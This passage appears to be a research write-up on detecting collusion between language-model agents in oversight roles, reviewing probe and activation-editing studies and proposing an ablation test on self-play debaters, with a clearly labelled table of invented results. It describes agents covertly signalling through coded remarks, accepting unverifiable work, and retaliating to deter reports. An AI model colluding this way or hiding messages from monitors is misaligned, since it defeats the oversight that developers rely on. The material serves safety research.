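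The benchmark also contains evidence that the other colluder had little effect. In some episodes, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents the collusion instruction but told them to act alone, with no private channel and no reason to think anyone else had received it. All the instructed agents voted for the target in 43% of these episodes, compared with 41% when they could coordinate. The agents may have been following the same instruction separately, with little regard for each other.

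That wouldn't count as strategic collusion, and it would make the benchmark poorly suited to the ablation test. A researcher could erase a colluder's entire representation of its partner, see no change in the colluder's vote, and correctly conclude that the vote didn't depend on that representation.

Rose and colleagues nearly built this requirement into NARCBench. Their first definition of collusion requires an agent to stop acting harmfully if some piece of the group's communication is removed. They dropped this condition in practice because checking it means rerunning an episode without the communication, which isn't always possible. They note that the core scenarios allow such reruns, and they plan to try them. If colluders voted the same way without their private conversation, there would be little point in looking for an opponent representation behind the vote.

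### Concepts that only the colluding pair shares

Comparing the two colluders' activations might make it easier to find a representation of the other colluder. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) made this comparison with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 284-billion-parameter model, on the NARCBench core scenarios.

They used the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens. It converts an earlier layer's activations into the form they would typically have by the last layer before it applies the model's final output step. Leaving out a rescaling step, the score for a word c is:

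score(c) = w · Jh

Here h is the activation vector at the earlier layer, and w is the vector that the output step uses for word c. The matrix J measures how much small changes at the earlier layer affect the last layer, averaged over many prompts. The highest-scoring words are those the model is disposed to say, whether or not it says them. J-space is the part of the activations that a small number of these word directions can describe.

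Molinari and Bettineschi looked at the ten highest-scoring words in each of 20 layers, just before an agent began its reply. Words about misrepresentation, concealment or remorse appeared for 86 of 100 colluders. When the same agents were given honest system prompts instead, such words appeared for 33. Words of remorse, such as "regret" and "apologize", showed the clearest difference, appearing for 51 colluders and only 3 of their honest versions.

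They then asked which of these concepts belonged only to the colluding pair. For agents i and j in a group of N, the formula compares how strongly the pair shares a concept with how strongly each of them shares it with outsiders:

r = g(i,j) − [sum over outsiders k of g(i,k) + g(j,k)] / 2(N − 2)

In the simplest version, g is 1 if both agents have the concept and 0 otherwise, and negative values of r count as zero. Suppose both colluders on a four-agent committee have the concept "mislead" and neither honest agent does. Then r = 1 − 0 = 1. If one honest agent also has it, two of the four pairs of a colluder and an honest agent share the concept, so r = 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. In 35 of the 50 collusion runs, the colluding pair had at least one concept from the three groups with r = 1. In 4 of the 50 control runs, at least one pair had such a concept.

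The contrast between colluders and other agents is striking, but some difference was almost guaranteed because Molinari and Bettineschi chose the words from those that were unusually common in colluders' readings. Testing the same words on new scenarios would give a fairer estimate. The experiment also had no agents that were told to collude and refused. Their activations might contain "mislead" just as often, because their prompts would also ask them to mislead people.

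Even if the difference is real, two agents can share a concept, such as lying, without representing each other. The two colluders received similar instructions, which could explain why the same words appeared in both. To find out whether they represent each other, a researcher could compare them with agents given the same instruction but acting alone. Concepts that appear only when an agent has a fellow colluder would be better candidates for ablation.

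The comparison is still useful as a monitor because it needs no examples of collusion. Molinari and Bettineschi turned a more detailed version of the formula into a detector that reached an average AUROC of 0.921 on the core scenarios, compared with 0.993 for the trained probes. When it flagged a core run, it correctly split the four agents into two pairs 99% of the time. It can't identify which pair is colluding, because each pair serves as the outsiders for the other.

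However, this method would be hard to use on an oversight pair. With only two models there are no outsiders, and the formula divides by zero. A developer could add unrelated models for comparison, but the method also assumes that honest agents have the same role. Its average score dropped to 0.519 on the NARCBench tasks where agents had different roles, such as developer and reviewer, and the researchers had only one reading per agent. An honest generator and critic would differ from outsiders in much the same way.

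### Changing what one agent reads from another

The blackjack task gives better evidence about one agent's representation of another, because the receiver has to extract something the sender knows. The receiver learns from the sender's remark whether the count is negative, neutral or high ("hot" in the benchmark). In one game, the pair agreed that upbeat remarks would mean "hot".

Molinari and Bettineschi read the receiver's activations at the end of the sender's remark. Words associated with the correct count appeared in 41% of negative hands, 54% of neutral hands and 62% of hot hands. When they gave the receiver an honest prompt and the same remark, words associated with any one count appeared in at most 10% of hands. So the receiver seems to decode the remark when it is colluding, but not when it has no information about the code.

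They then edited this information by measuring, at each of the 20 layers, how far the activations extended along the "HOT" and "Negative" directions and swapping the two values. If the values were 1 and 5, the swap made them 5 and 1. A stronger version moved each value 25% further, to 6 and 0. They didn't edit the last position in the text, so any effect on the answer had to come from earlier positions. To get the answer, they began a private note to the receiver about the count and checked which of "negative", "neutral" and "hot" was the most likely next word.

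The table shows how often the receiver read a hand as hot:

| True count | No edit | Exact exchange | Stronger exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative (61 hands) | 2% | 30% | 57% |
| Neutral (37 hands) | 8% | 8% | 24% |
| Hot (42 hands) | 81% | 90% | 90% |

The stronger exchange made the receiver misread 57% of negative hands as hot, compared with 2% without it. When random pairs of words were exchanged instead, the receiver misread at most 2%. This is good evidence that the receiver's answer depends on those directions, and not just that the directions contain the count.

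But the effect goes only one way. If the edit had exchanged the two signals, the receiver should have read hot hands as negative. It read none of them that way, and it read slightly more of them as hot than before. The edit may have pushed the receiver towards the word "hot" regardless of the sender's message. The random pairs don't rule this out, because none of them included a possible answer. Alternatively, the receiver may also represent a hot count through words such as "high" and "positive", which the edit didn't change.

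The experiment also doesn't go beyond the receiver's private note to test whether the receiver bets more after the edit, which matters because the collusion is meant to guide the bets. The receiver can also see the table, so it might work out part of the count from the cards. Changing only the sender's remark while keeping the cards the same would settle this.

With those reservations, the result shows that one language model can receive a hidden message from another, represent its meaning in a form researchers can read, and use that representation in its answer. This is closer to an opponent representation than the direction Mohsin and Rahman erased, because the count comes from the other agent. But the count is only the content of a message and contains no information about who the sender is or what the sender will do next.

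The code that the pair agreed on is more relevant because it is part of the sender's policy. The sender makes upbeat remarks when the count is high, and the receiver needs that rule to decode them. The experiment changed the result of the decoding, not the rule. In NARCBench, agents invent a new code for each game, so a researcher could test the rule itself by copying in the receiver's activations from the point where it agreed on a different code in another game. If the receiver relies on those activations, it should misread the sender's remarks in the way the other code predicts.

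### Collusion without instructions

In all but one of these experiments, the collusion began with an instruction, and the exception used replies from agents that had been following one. Developers worry about failures that would start without an instruction. Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) created a setting closer to that case, and Rose and colleagues reran it with Qwen3. Two agents judge each other's work over ten rounds, but a mistake in the message limit stops them from sending enough information to check it properly, and some accept the work anyway. This setting resembles the one in *Sticky Collusion*, where agents also approved work that they couldn't verify.

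At least one agent colluded in 229 of the 480 rounds. Rose and colleagues applied the probes they had trained on committees, without further training. Three of the five methods were no better than chance, with AUROCs from 0.49 to 0.51. The other two, which use whole activation vectors rather than only a score along the probe's direction, reached 0.64 and 0.73. So the activations may contain some sign of this behaviour, but it is not clearly the same sign that the probe learned from instructed colluders.

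Mohsin and Rahman tested their probe on the episodes that Shi and colleagues had released, and its AUROC was 0.50. A classifier that only counted words reached 0.89, because the agents discussed the collusion openly. In the rerun, Claude Sonnet 5 found collusive reasoning in only 2 of the 229 rounds. The two results come from different episodes, and the second covers only the agents' explanations of their verdicts and their later reflections. Still, a developer couldn't count on agents to state what they are doing.

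The probes may have failed for several reasons. They were trained on secret schemes, and agents that collude openly have nothing to conceal, so the signal the probes detect may be absent. The training tasks were also very different from reviewing, and a probe trained on reviewing agents might do better. Or the agents may not have been colluding in any meaningful sense. Rose and colleagues say they can't yet tell whether the agents acted deliberately or just showed poor judgement.

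To settle that last question, researchers would have to force one agent to start rejecting work, because reading the activations more accurately wouldn't be enough. Neither study tried forcing this deviation on the reviewing agents.

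## How to run the test on an oversight pair

A search of research preprints found no experiment that erases a model's representation of its opponent and then checks whether an oversight failure goes away, whether the pair is two debaters, a prover and verifier, or a generator and critic. The search was not exhaustive, so one may exist.

The nearest case is a judge that favours its own work. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct choose between its own summary of a news article and one by GPT-3.5. To separate favouritism from deserved wins, three models from other families voted on which summary was better. The best steering vectors reversed 97% of the judge's undeserved votes for itself, but they also reversed between 47% and 93% of the deserved ones. The experiment added vectors instead of erasing a representation, and it did not use a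 pair of models trained together.

*Silent Dissent* (2026) intervenes inside debating models, but it edits a debater's own original premise rather than anything about the opponent. Injecting that premise into debaters that had given in restored their original answer in two Qwen models but not in Gemma.

The experiment described below is therefore a proposal, and its details are suggestions.

### Debaters as a test bed

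Debate training by self-play is a good starting point because researchers have already done it with an open model. Kenton and colleagues trained stronger debaters, but used closed Gemini models that outsiders can't probe. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael used Llama3-8B. Two copies read a short story and defend different answers to a question about it. The judge, a fine-tuned version of GPT-4-Turbo, sees only the passages that the debaters quote. Each debater writes an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a second speech after reading both openings. Each debater's reward is the judge's confidence in its answer.

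The researchers first trained the model on transcripts of debates between people and between GPT-4 debaters. In self-play, they sampled two speeches each time one debater's turn came and continued the debate from both. They scored each speech by the average reward of the endings that followed it, and trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring one. The fully trained model won 67% of debates against an average checkpoint, up from 31% before self-play, and the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points.

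However, these debaters may hardly respond to each other. The judge was right 77% of the time after debates and 75% of the time after reading speeches for both sides from models that never saw an opponent's arguments. The judge was equally accurate after one-turn debates, where nobody can reply. Erasing a debater's representation of its opponent can't change much if the debater ignores its opponent, so the researcher should first replace the opponent's opening speech with a different one and check that the second speech changes.

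The original game also leaves no room for collusion, because it is zero-sum and each debate stands alone. The proposal makes three changes:

- Pairs play a series of debates and keep the transcripts. After each debate there is a 90% chance of another, which makes the discount factor 0.9 and the average series ten debates long.
- Before the second speech, each debater checks the other's quotations, some of which the researcher has altered. It can report the misquotations or wave them through.
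- The training reward comes from the payoffs in the earlier game between reviewers A and B. The judge still picks an answer, but its accuracy now serves only as a measure of whether the oversight works.

In this *threat game*, both debaters can keep waving because each would punish the other for reporting. The researcher also needs a failure that involves no threat, to check that her test can distinguish the two. She can use a *free-pass game*, in which waving earns one point more than reporting whatever the other debater does.

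*PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a real example of such an incentive in the game that Cahyono also used. The rules require agents to send each other complete logs, but the agents can't do so. An agent earns 10 points when its verdict on the other agent's work is right, and about 87% of that work is correct. Accepting without the log therefore earns 8.7 points on average and rejecting earns 1.3, whatever verdict the other agent gives, so both agents can come to accept everything without anticipating each other.

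Removing an adversary is another way to produce a failure on purpose. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) describes an idealised game in which one model finds evidence, another decides whether to answer from it, and an adversary tries to trick the second model into rejecting good evidence. Without the adversary, the only equilibrium is a trivial one in which the evidence is as easy as possible and the threshold for accepting it is zero.

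### Producing the failure

The researcher trains about ten pairs on each game, changing only the random seed. The collusion has to come from the rewards, because training can override an instruction to collude. When Kenton and colleagues instructed their generator to give wrong answers, training overrode the instruction and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak.

Some pairs in the threat game will probably report each other, just as the agents of Weis and colleagues defected when they never met fixed-rule players. Adding such players to the training might make collusion more common. The researcher should keep the runs in which the pair doesn't collude, because the share of runs that end in collusion is itself a result.

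She also needs to define failure before she starts. One definition is that both debaters report fewer than 10% of the planted misquotations, with no change over the last fifth of training. Two strategies could still be changing together while the average stays stable, so she should also play debaters from neighbouring checkpoints against each other, as Kenton and colleagues did.

### Opponents, labels and probes

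If a debater has only played against its own copy, the researcher has no differences between opponents to label. After training, she freezes the debater and has it play against its copy, earlier checkpoints of itself, a model from another family and scripted players. For a scripted player, a simple program chooses the verdicts and a language model writes the speeches, so she can vary policy and writing style independently. Otherwise, a probe for policy might only detect who wrote the speech.

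The three kinds of opponent representation need separate labels:

| Label | Possible values | How to test the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Copy, earlier checkpoint, model from another family | New stories, with every speech paraphrased |
| Policy | Always waves, always reports, reports only after being reported | Speeches written by a model that the probe never saw in training |
| Next response | Will report or wave in the next debate | Opponents that the probe never saw in training |

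The researcher has to take the last label from what the opponent does next. This label differs from the policy label because an opponent that retaliates will wave or report depending on what the debater has just done. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) makes a similar separation in 12,000 decisions from games that Qwen2.5-7B played against six kinds of opponent. Its more detailed labels record both the opponent's class of strategy and its next action. It also splits the data by complete matches, so moves from one match never appear in both the training and test sets. The researcher should likewise keep all the debates in a series in the same set.

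She should take her first readings right after the debater has read the opponent's speech. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) interrupted debating agents at that point, before they had done any reasoning of their own, and often got the same change of answer that the full debate would have produced. A probe placed only at the end of the debater's reply could miss the point when the opponent's influence takes effect. The best layer may also differ between labels. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* used layer 10 of Qwen3 32B to probe for the opponent's strategy, but layer 50 or later to probe for the opponent's type.

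Each probe has to outperform a classifier given only the text. It should also work on instructions with unfamiliar wording. Mohsin and Rahman wrote every instruction in five versions and tested each probe only on scenarios and wordings absent from its training data. They also registered the success criteria for their later experiments before running them. The researcher should likewise register her labels, layers and thresholds in advance, because with three labels and dozens of layers, some probe will look good by chance.

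### Ablations, forced reports and further training

The researcher next erases identity, policy and next response from debater B, first separately and then all together. She compares these four versions of B with three controls: an intact B, one missing a random direction that carries as much signal, and one missing an unrelated feature, such as where the story is set. She uses new probes at later layers to check that the erased information has not come back.

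To run each version with and without a forced report by debater A, she copies a series at a chosen point, replaces A's verdict with a report in one copy, and lets the other continue normally. The two copies have the same history, so any difference between them comes from the report or from chance. She should force reports early, midway and late in the series, since B's representation of its opponent may stop updating.

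A third copy should contain a surprise that gives B nothing to punish, such as A conceding an argument it was winning. If B starts reporting after that as well, it is probably reacting to anything unusual rather than retaliating. This control matters because the pricing programs reacted to forced price increases the same way they reacted to price cuts.

Finally, A resumes training against a frozen B. In separate runs from the same checkpoint, B is intact, has its opponent representations erased, or has a random direction erased. The researcher makes A report in one debate out of ten so that its training includes the reward for reporting. If she trains B too, she has to refit the erasers regularly, because B could learn to store the same information in another direction.

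Further training need not take much compute. Luo and colleagues changed the behaviour of a 27-billion-parameter open model with a small set of added weights and fewer than 200 training interactions, each six episodes long. They changed the reward without ablating anything, so the training here could take more compute.

In every condition, the researcher counts the planted misquotations that each debater reports and the accurate quotations that it wrongly reports.

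### How many episodes and how many training runs

Mohsin and Rahman's erasure, which lowered the success rate of collusion from 0.41 to 0.26, gives an idea of the effect size to plan for. To tell two success rates p₁ and p₂ apart, the approximate number of independent episodes in each arm is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For these rates:

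n = 7.85 × (0.242 + 0.192) / 0.0225 ≈ 152

Each arm needs about 150 episodes. An episode here is a whole series of debates, because debates within a series influence one another. Seven versions of B, each with and without a forced report, make 14 arms, so each trained pair needs about 2,100 series. If the effect were half as large, a drop from 0.41 to 0.335, each arm would need about 650.

Series that use the same story may not be independent either. If ten series share each story and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.2, each group of ten contains as much information as about 3.6 independent series (10/(1 + 9 × 0.2)). The researcher would then need about 425 series in each arm instead of 152.

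These numbers are enough for a claim about one trained pair, such as "this debater stops retaliating when its representation of the opponent's policy is ablated", but not for a claim about which equilibria training leads to. For that, each training run counts as one observation, however many episodes it provides, because another seed might have produced honest debaters.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain how the number of seeds determines the risk of error when researchers compare two training methods. *What Broke & Why* (2026) applies the standard formula to the training of language models:

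seeds per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ is the difference to detect. With a measured σ of about 0.05, detecting a gain of five percentage points takes 16 seeds per arm, and detecting a gain of two points takes about 99. An oversight failure should produce a larger effect, but the spread will probably be larger too, since some pairs may collapse and others may not. If σ were 0.15, detecting a difference of 20 points would take nine seeds per arm.

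The test needs several runs even if every pair behaves as predicted. If all three ablated pairs escape the failure and all three intact pairs stay in it, an exact test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.10. With four pairs in each arm, it gives 0.03. Ten pairs is a reasonable first target, and resuming each pair from the same checkpoint in every arm makes the comparison more sensitive. Testing a claim about how the failure arose takes more compute, because new pairs must be trained from the beginning with the ablation in place.

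### Three invented results

The numbers in this table are invented. Each is an average over ten trained pairs in which both debaters had stopped reporting. "Ablated" means the researcher has erased all three opponent representations from B.

| Share of planted misquotations reported (invented) | Favours collusion | Favours an artefact | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| By B, with no intervention | 5% | 6% | 8% |
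| By B, ablated | 6% | 6% | 21% |
| By B after a forced report by A | 82% | 7% | 47% |
| By B after a forced report, ablated | 17% | 6% | 26% |
| By B after a forced report, random direction erased | 80% | 7% | 45% |
| By B after a forced report, unrelated feature erased | 78% | 8% | 29% |
| By A after further training against an intact B | 9% | 71% | 38% |
| By A after further training against an ablated B | 76% | 70% | 55% |

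In the first column, ablation alone has no effect, which matches the earlier table's prediction for when both debaters are waving. The dependence appears after the forced report, when B retaliates. Ablating B's representation of A removes most of the retaliation, but ablating something else does not. The last two rows show that the threat of retaliation affects A, which learns to report only when B can't punish it.

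Suppose erasing identity alone leaves B's retaliation at 79%, while erasing policy alone lowers it to 20%. B would then punish anyone who reports. Replacing A with another developer's model might not help for long, because the new model could learn not to report for the same reason.

In the second column, B ignores what A does, so the ablation has no dependence to remove. A starts reporting once the researcher makes it try, whether or not B is ablated, which suggests that poor exploration kept the failure going. Before drawing that conclusion, the researcher should check that the same erasure affects B in a task where B clearly adapts to its opponent. The researcher should also check that B does not retaliate against forced reports at earlier checkpoints, to rule out a strategy that became a habit.

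In the third column, the ablation nearly halves B's reaction to the forced report, which could easily be mistaken for weak collusion. Erasing the story's setting reduces the reaction almost as much, so the damage may have little to do with the opponent. The rise from 8% to 21% after ablation alone isn't encouraging either if B also reports 20% of the accurate quotations, because B would then be objecting almost at random.

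The averages in the last two rows of that column combine two kinds of run. Suppose that A reports about 90% of misquotations in some runs and hardly any in the others, and that the high-reporting runs make up four of the ten against an intact B and six of the ten against an ablated B. Distinguishing 40% from 60% would take about 95 runs per arm, so the researcher would do better to find a more precise eraser before doing more training runs.

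### Cheaper tests

Some useful tests need no access to activations, and the simplest needs no model. The researcher can work out from the reward whether it favors the failure regardless of what the opponent does. In the game that Luo and colleagues studied, it does, and the incentive is stronger for more capable agents because the other agent's work is correct more often. A penalty for accepting bad work would have to be very large to change this. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 point, a wrong rejection loses 1, and a wrong acceptance loses 1 + λ. If 87% of the work is correct, accepting without the log scores better on average than rejecting without it until λ exceeds about 11.

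Luo and colleagues instead trained the agents with a reward that subtracts 1 for any acceptance without the log and nothing for a rejection. Mutual acceptance fell from 65.0% to 1.0% of episodes. The trained agent still withheld acceptance when paired with an untrained agent that accepted freely. Developers could fix such a system without learning whether the agents represent each other.

Swapping the opponent is more informative when the incentives alone don't determine the agents' behavior. In the pricing experiments, re-pairing broke the coordination, but language models can behave differently. When Cahyono replaced one agent with a newcomer from another model family while rewards continued, the agents returned to mutual acceptance within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs. In two of the three models, mutual acceptance returned faster with one former colluder than it developed between two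 fresh agents. A former colluder can therefore spread the failure without depending on any particular partner. But a swap changes the opponent's style, ability and history at once, so it can't show which of them mattered.

Hiding identity is a much smaller change. *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) studied cases where an agent and its peer had given different answers, and measured how often the agent switched to the peer's answer and how often it kept its own. For Qwen-32B on MMLU, the rate of switching exceeded the rate of keeping by 0.608. When the researchers removed the labels that showed which answer was the agent's own, the gap fell to 0.024. Both agents were copies of the same model, so on average neither answer deserved more trust, and the labels accounted for nearly all of the deference.

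A researcher can also do the reverse and state the opponent's identity in the prompt. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) adds a note that the debater's opponent is a copy of itself. If a critic becomes more lenient when such a note is added above the same solution, the stated identity affects its judgement. If its leniency doesn't change, the critic might still recognise its copy's style. The judge that Barzdukas and colleagues tested favoured its own summaries even when the prompt did not identify their writer.

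When agents keep a record of past rounds, deleting parts of it can show where the failure is stored. Cahyono found that deleting the past chat ended mutual acceptance between GPT-6-Luna agents and reduced it to 45% of episodes for Gemini agents, but did not change how DeepSeek agents behaved. Repairing the cause, so that complete logs could get through, worked for all three. Agents that had been accepting everything then accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work.

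Ablation can remove one kind of information about the opponent without changing the text of the debate, which swapping the opponent or deleting the chat cannot do. A new opponent writes different speeches, and deleting the chat also deletes whatever the agents had learned about the task. Ablation also suits failures that training has put into the weights, because there is no record to delete. If ablation shows that a critic relies on the opponent's identity, the developer can try rotating critics. If the critic relies on an expectation of retaliation, the developer would do better to stop rewards from carrying over between rounds.

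Forced reports are also among the easier tests to run, since the researcher only has to replace one verdict in the transcript. She should run them before fitting any probes. If B gives the same verdicts after a forced report at every checkpoint and with every new opponent, there is no sign of a dependence for an ablation to explain, and she can focus on the rewards and the exploration instead.
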